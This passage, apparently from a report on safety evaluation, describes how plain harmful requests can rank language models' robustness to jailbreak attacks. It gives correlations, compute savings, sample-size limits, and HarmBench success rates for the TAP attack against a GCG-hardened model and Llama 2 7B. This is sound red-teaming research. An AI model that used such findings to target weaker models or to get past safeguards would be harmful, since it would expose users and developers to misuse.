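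Across model families, ranking models by the plain requests gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the full set of attacks, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.94. Kendall's correlation was 0.83, meaning that about nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order. A developer could therefore use the plain requests to choose between versions of a model during safety training. With 300 requests, testing each version would take five minutes instead of the 144 hours needed for the attacks.

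This saving of about 1,700 times is far larger than any speed-up of the search itself, but the plain requests only show which model is likely to be weaker, not how weak it is. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of them, including models that the attacks broke much more often.

They also need a large enough sample. A model that complies with 1% of plain requests has a 61% chance of refusing all of the first 50, and so looking the same as a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than the other low-compute tests only with 50 or more requests, and they expect that minimum to rise as models become more robust.

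The ranking can also fail for a model with unusual training. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, TAP succeeded on 76.5% with the model trained to withstand GCG and 5.5% with Llama 2 7B, although the two models complied with nearly the same share when asked directly (1% and 0%).
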